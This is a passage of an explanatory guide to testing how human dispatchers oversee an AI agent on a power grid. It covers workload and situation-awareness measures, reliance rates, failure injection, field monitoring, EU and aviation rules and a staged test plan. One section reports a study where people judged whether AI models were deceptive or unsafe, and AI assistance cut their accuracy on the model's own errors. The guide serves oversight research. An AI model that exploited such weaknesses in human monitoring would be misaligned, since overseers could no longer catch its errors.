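The analysis describes the job without the agent, and the agent will change the job. Analysts should therefore repeat at least part of the analysis after dispatchers have used a prototype.

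### Workload and situation awareness in a simulator

In a simulator, operators can face the same emergency with and without the agent. Testers record what the operators do and how quickly, and add other measures for what these actions don't show.

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of aspects, they pick the one that contributed more to their workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times they pick it.

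workload = Σ (rating × weight) / 15

A dispatcher might answer like this after a simulated line failure:

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The products add up to 1,080, so the score is 72. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 53 for the same answers. Anyone comparing two studies needs to know which version each used.

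The total can also stay the same when an agent makes one part of the work much worse. If an agent lowered this dispatcher's mental demand from 80 to 65 but raised frustration from 40 to 100, the score would still be 72, so testers should report all six ratings. Because people answer afterwards, a single score may also cover both a calm hour and eight frantic minutes. A low score may only mean that the dispatcher has stopped following the process.

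The best-known method for measuring situation awareness is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, such as what the load on V208 is (perception), why it is rising (understanding) and which line will overload next (anticipation). They then compare the answers with the simulator's record and calculate the share of correct answers to each question.

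SAGAT partly tests memory. A dispatcher who knows where to find the load on V208 may have no reason to remember it, so the questions should come from the task analysis and cover what people need to keep in mind. The stops also interrupt the work, and people learn from them what to memorise. An alternative is to leave the screens on and measure how long the person takes to answer, which can also work in a live control room if the questions are brief.

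Neither method measures how well operators understand the agent unless testers add questions about it. A dispatcher may understand the grid perfectly but not know that the agent's plan uses measurements from 11:50.

### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

A common trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as being wary of the system, and seven express trust, such as finding it reliable. Researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve. The result measures an attitude, so a high score such as 6 is reasonable for an excellent agent but alarming for a poor one.

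Self-reported reliance predicts behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the AI's explanations gave higher ratings, while those who used the underlying evidence gave lower ones. A company that picked the interface with the highest reliance ratings could therefore discourage people from looking at the evidence.

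*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. It gives two reasons why trust and reliance can differ. People may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, and they may have to rely on a system they don't trust. A dispatcher with two minutes left to decide could easily be in that second position.

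Counting how often people agree with the agent doesn't show how much it influenced them, because they may have reached the same answer independently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. But someone who always switched would score 100%, so a useful measure also has to consider whether the advice was right.

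### The two reliance rates

Schemmer and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2023, and about half of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis use it. The operator answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions, which amount to two rates:

switch rate = cases the operator corrects / cases where the operator is first wrong and the advice is right

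stay rate = cases the operator keeps right / cases where the operator is first right and the advice is wrong

The technical names are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Together with the number of cases, the rates give the effect of the advice:

net gain = correctable cases × switch rate − misleading cases × (1 − stay rate)

A case is correctable if the advice could fix the operator's mistake, and misleading if it could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose an operator has a switch rate of 75% and a stay rate of 40%.

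| | Mostly correctable | Mostly misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctable cases | 60 | 30 |
| Mistakes corrected | 45 | 22.5 |
| Misleading cases | 40 | 70 |
| Right answers lost | 24 | 42 |
| Net gain | +21 | −19.5 |
| Right answers: operator alone | 40 | 70 |
| Right answers: agent alone | 60 | 30 |
| Right answers: together | 61 | 50.5 |

The operator behaves identically in both columns, but the advice adds 21 correct decisions when most cases are correctable and loses about 20 in the other column. In the mostly correctable column, the pair also shows complementarity, outperforming both the operator and the agent alone, but only by one case. At these rates, the advice helps only if there are at least 0.8 correctable cases for every misleading one.

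*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher switch rate than explanations that listed features, but a lower stay rate than no explanation. Whether examples are an improvement depends on how often the agent is wrong when its operator is right, so a study that reports these rates without the number of cases can't show whether an agent helps.

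An overall score can rise without people getting better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but found no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

Asking operators for an answer before showing them the advice is also a form of cognitive forcing, so it may change the behaviour that testers want to measure. If the finished agent will show its advice immediately, testers should also test that version and compare operators' final accuracy with that of similar operators who worked alone on the same cases.

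### The best result the information allows

The two rates don't show how well anyone could have done. An operator may accept bad advice because the available information gives no hint that it is bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker also knows how often each answer is right in similar cases.

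The usual way of describing results is contradictory. When a team does worse than the AI alone, researchers conclude that people relied on the AI too little. But when they look at individual errors, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on it too much.

To resolve this, Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, whether or not it is right. They then calculate four values:

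- The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result when choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result when following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The actual result is what the person achieved.

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

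discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual result) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the example with 60 correctable and 40 misleading cases, suppose the agent used fresh data in 50 cases and was right in 45 of them. It used old data in the other 50 and was right in 15. Always following the agent gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. Following it only when its data are fresh gives 80, which is the benchmark, with 45 right answers from the agent and 35 from the operator.

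The operator followed the agent in 69 cases and got 61 right. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 69 times would do so in all 50 cases with fresh data and 19 with old data, and would get 72.4 right on average. Of the possible improvement of 20 correct decisions, the reliance loss is therefore 7.6, or 38%, and the discrimination loss is 11.4, or 57%. The operator achieved the remaining 5%.

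Telling this operator to trust the agent less would address the smaller loss, but showing how old the agent's data are would help with the larger one.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. They relied on the AI somewhat too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity with any interface.

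The benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is different. An estimate that assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known each outcome is too high, and one that groups similar cases is too low. Guo and colleagues tried both methods and reached the same conclusions with each. A grid company with a few dozen unusual disturbances might get a very wide range between the two estimates.

### Injecting failures

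A good agent is rarely wrong, so an ordinary trial provides little data on the stay rate. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, a tester needs about 250 pieces of advice to see five errors. Testers therefore inject failures, for example by making the agent recommend a harmful action, use old data, miss a fault or stop working.

These tests can reveal harm that average results hide. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses judged whether patients' cases were emergencies. The nurses consistently misclassified cases they handled easily alone when they were shown misleading AI predictions. They did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong.

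Whether people correct an error can depend on who they think made it. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. A trial could therefore give a different stay rate if a person secretly plays the agent or if the advice appears to come from a colleague.

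The number of injected failures also affects the result. People who see an error every few minutes will start looking for the next one, so a trial with many errors probably makes operators look more careful than they would be after six months without an error. One remedy is to give each operator a long run of good advice followed by a single serious error, and to report the response to that error separately. This yields only one observation per person, so even if all 24 dispatchers in a trial caught the error, the true miss rate could still be about 12%.

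Gradual failures need their own test. In the heart-sound trial, few physicians noticed that the AI was getting worse.

### An average that hides a large change

Research on overseeing AI systems provides the clearest recent example of why testers should score the agent's errors separately. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI model was being deceptive and whether an agent's plan was unsafe.

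One group worked alone. A second group saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with short reasons. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

| | Alone | With Sonnet's candidates | With Gemini's subtasks |
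| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's candidates, overall accuracy barely moved. But on questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points, and on questions it got right, it rose by 7.3. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions, so the two changes almost cancel out:

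0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

These changes matter differently to someone whose job is to catch the model's errors. On 12.7% of all questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. When people could see the candidates on the screen, the share of questions that they got right and Sonnet got wrong fell to about 7%. In two of the datasets, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was correct, people who picked a candidate chose the correct one only 11% and 16% of the time.

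The study doesn't prove the assistance caused the drop, because Shi and colleagues recruited the groups separately and have no record of random assignment. They also scored people against the answer each model gave when working alone, which was not always the answer it showed them. On two datasets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. But both kinds of assistance were followed by a similar drop, and other experiments also show that people accept wrong advice.

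The researchers also report two mistakes they caught in their own data. On one dataset, each question had about seven answers from people working alone and three from people with assistance. A vote among seven is more accurate than a vote among three, so people seemed to do better without help. On another, the software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, compared with 0.08% of the answers from the group with subtasks. Mistakes like these could easily change whether an agent passes a trial, so testers should check how many answers they count in each condition.

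### Field trials and monitoring after release

A field trial can begin in shadow mode, in which the agent works on live data but operators don't see its advice. The organisation learns how accurate the agent and the operators each are alone on real cases. It can also count how many of those cases are correctable and how many are misleading, which it can't learn from a simulator because testers choose the cases there.

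Once operators see the advice, a log can show what the operator and the agent each contribute. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced, found and fixed each error in three experiments that a person ran with a team of agents. The person found 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrected errors in the three experiments, and the lead agent found 18%, 25% and 22%. These figures exclude errors that the person or agent found in their own work. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made scientific sense.

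Such a log contains only the errors that someone found. The most dangerous ones are those that both the operator and the agent miss, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that health systems should audit exactly this. A second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the clinician. Shi and colleagues measure the excess as

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(operator wrong) × P(agent wrong)

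If an operator is wrong in 20% of cases and an agent in 10%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 2% of cases. If an audit finds that both were wrong in 6%, the excess is four percentage points, and the agent is a much weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests. The audit needs correct answers from another source, such as an inspection or a later diagnosis.

Monitoring should also cover the operators' own skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular tests with the AI switched off and calculate

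drift = (unaided performance now − unaided performance before) / time between tests

The measure was tried only in a computer simulation. In practice, the main difficulty is noise. If operators get about 80% of cases right, a drop of five percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance without roughly 500 cases in each round. A company would have to pool results from all its operators, or give the same people closely matched cases in each round.

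Another method comes from airport security, where some X-ray machines project fictional weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener immediately afterwards. An organisation could similarly insert harmful proposals among those an operator reviews, as long as software outside the agent prevents anyone from carrying them out. Operators should know that this happens, and the results shouldn't affect their careers, or they will look for the tests instead of the errors.

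### Weaknesses shared by many studies

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. Tests with lay people can show that a button is confusing, but their reliance rates are a poor substitute for an operator's because they know less about the task and lose little if they are wrong. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to determine. Experts have more knowledge to help them reject bad advice, but the nurses and teachers were misled despite being professionals.

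Trials are also usually too short for people to lose a skill, grow careless or learn where the agent is weak. Missing the first two effects would make the agent look better than it is, and missing the third would make it look worse.

Simulated users, usually language models playing a person, let developers run thousands of trials overnight. These trials can reveal that an agent asks the wrong questions or gets stuck. But simulated users have no job to protect and may behave more rationally than real people, so a simulated dispatcher might make automation bias look rarer than it is. The simulated dispatcher's stay rate shouldn't count as evidence until someone has compared it with the rate for real dispatchers in the same scenarios.

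Many studies also never test the agent alone, which limited the 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI. This is the easiest weakness to correct when cases have fixed answers, since researchers only have to run the agent on the questions they gave people.

### What regulators require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. The article sets no minimum stay rate and prescribes no test, so a company has to decide what evidence would show that its oversight works.

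The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. The rules for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Critical infrastructure falls under the December 2027 date, as the law firm DLA Piper notes.

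Aviation guidance is more specific about the person's role, but much of it is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) groups AI systems that involve a person into three levels. At level 1 the system assists people, at level 2 it decides or acts under their oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time intervention. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the organisation will detect declining performance after deployment.

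EASA published draft specifications in November 2025 in response to the AI Act. A second proposal would link them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The latest draft of the agency's concept paper, which adds level 3, was open for comments until 12 August 2026. These drafts have no application date comparable to those in the AI Act.

Under one of EASA's principles, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Reliance rates therefore matter to a regulator, because an operator with a stay rate of 40% isn't fully verifying the agent's output. Nor is the check independent if the operator sees the agent's answer first.

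### A test plan for the grid

Suppose a grid company wants an agent that looks for missing generation and proposes remedies for overloads, with a dispatcher approving every switching action. The numbers below are illustrative, and the company should set its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | What happens | What the company measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task analysis | Analysts interview dispatchers about past disturbances | The decisions, the information each one needs and the time available |
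| Simulator | 24 dispatchers handle matched emergencies with and without the agent, in varied order | Time to identify the cause, length of overload, workload and situation awareness |
| Injected failures | The agent uses old data, proposes a harmful switch or stops working | Stay rate, response to the first error and time to take over |
| Shadow mode | The agent runs on live data for six months, unseen by dispatchers | Accuracy of each alone, errors in common, and correctable and misleading cases |
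| Limited use | Dispatchers see its analysis first and its proposed remedies later | Decisions, overrides and their results |
| After release | Regular drills without the agent, and new tests after each update | Unaided skill, reliance rates and errors in common |

The simulator scenarios should include one modelled on 4 July, in which a power station stops producing while its breaker stays closed. In one version the agent finds the missing generation, and in another it attributes the loss to the wrong station. A third version should have no effective remedy, because an agent that always proposes something could waste the few minutes available. Testers should also run the agent alone on every scenario in the simulator, where it can do no damage.

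Before dispatchers see any advice on live data, the company can combine the rates from the simulator with the cases from shadow mode. Suppose shadow mode produces 90 correctable cases and 10 misleading ones, and dispatchers still accept 75% of correct advice and reject 40% of misleading advice. The agent's advice would then correct 67.5 mistakes and spoil 6 right answers. That is a net benefit unless a spoiled answer does more than about eleven times as much harm as a corrected one does good. Wrongly opening a line could do far more harm than that, but a wrong guess about a faulty sensor probably wouldn't. The company should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of advice, and might approve the agent for finding missing generation while keeping its switching proposals in shadow mode.

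The company should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the agent. It could suspend a kind of advice if dispatchers miss an injected error that would have cut off customers, or if their unaided results fall by more than an agreed amount. The company should rerun the recorded cases and injected failures on each update before it reaches the control room.
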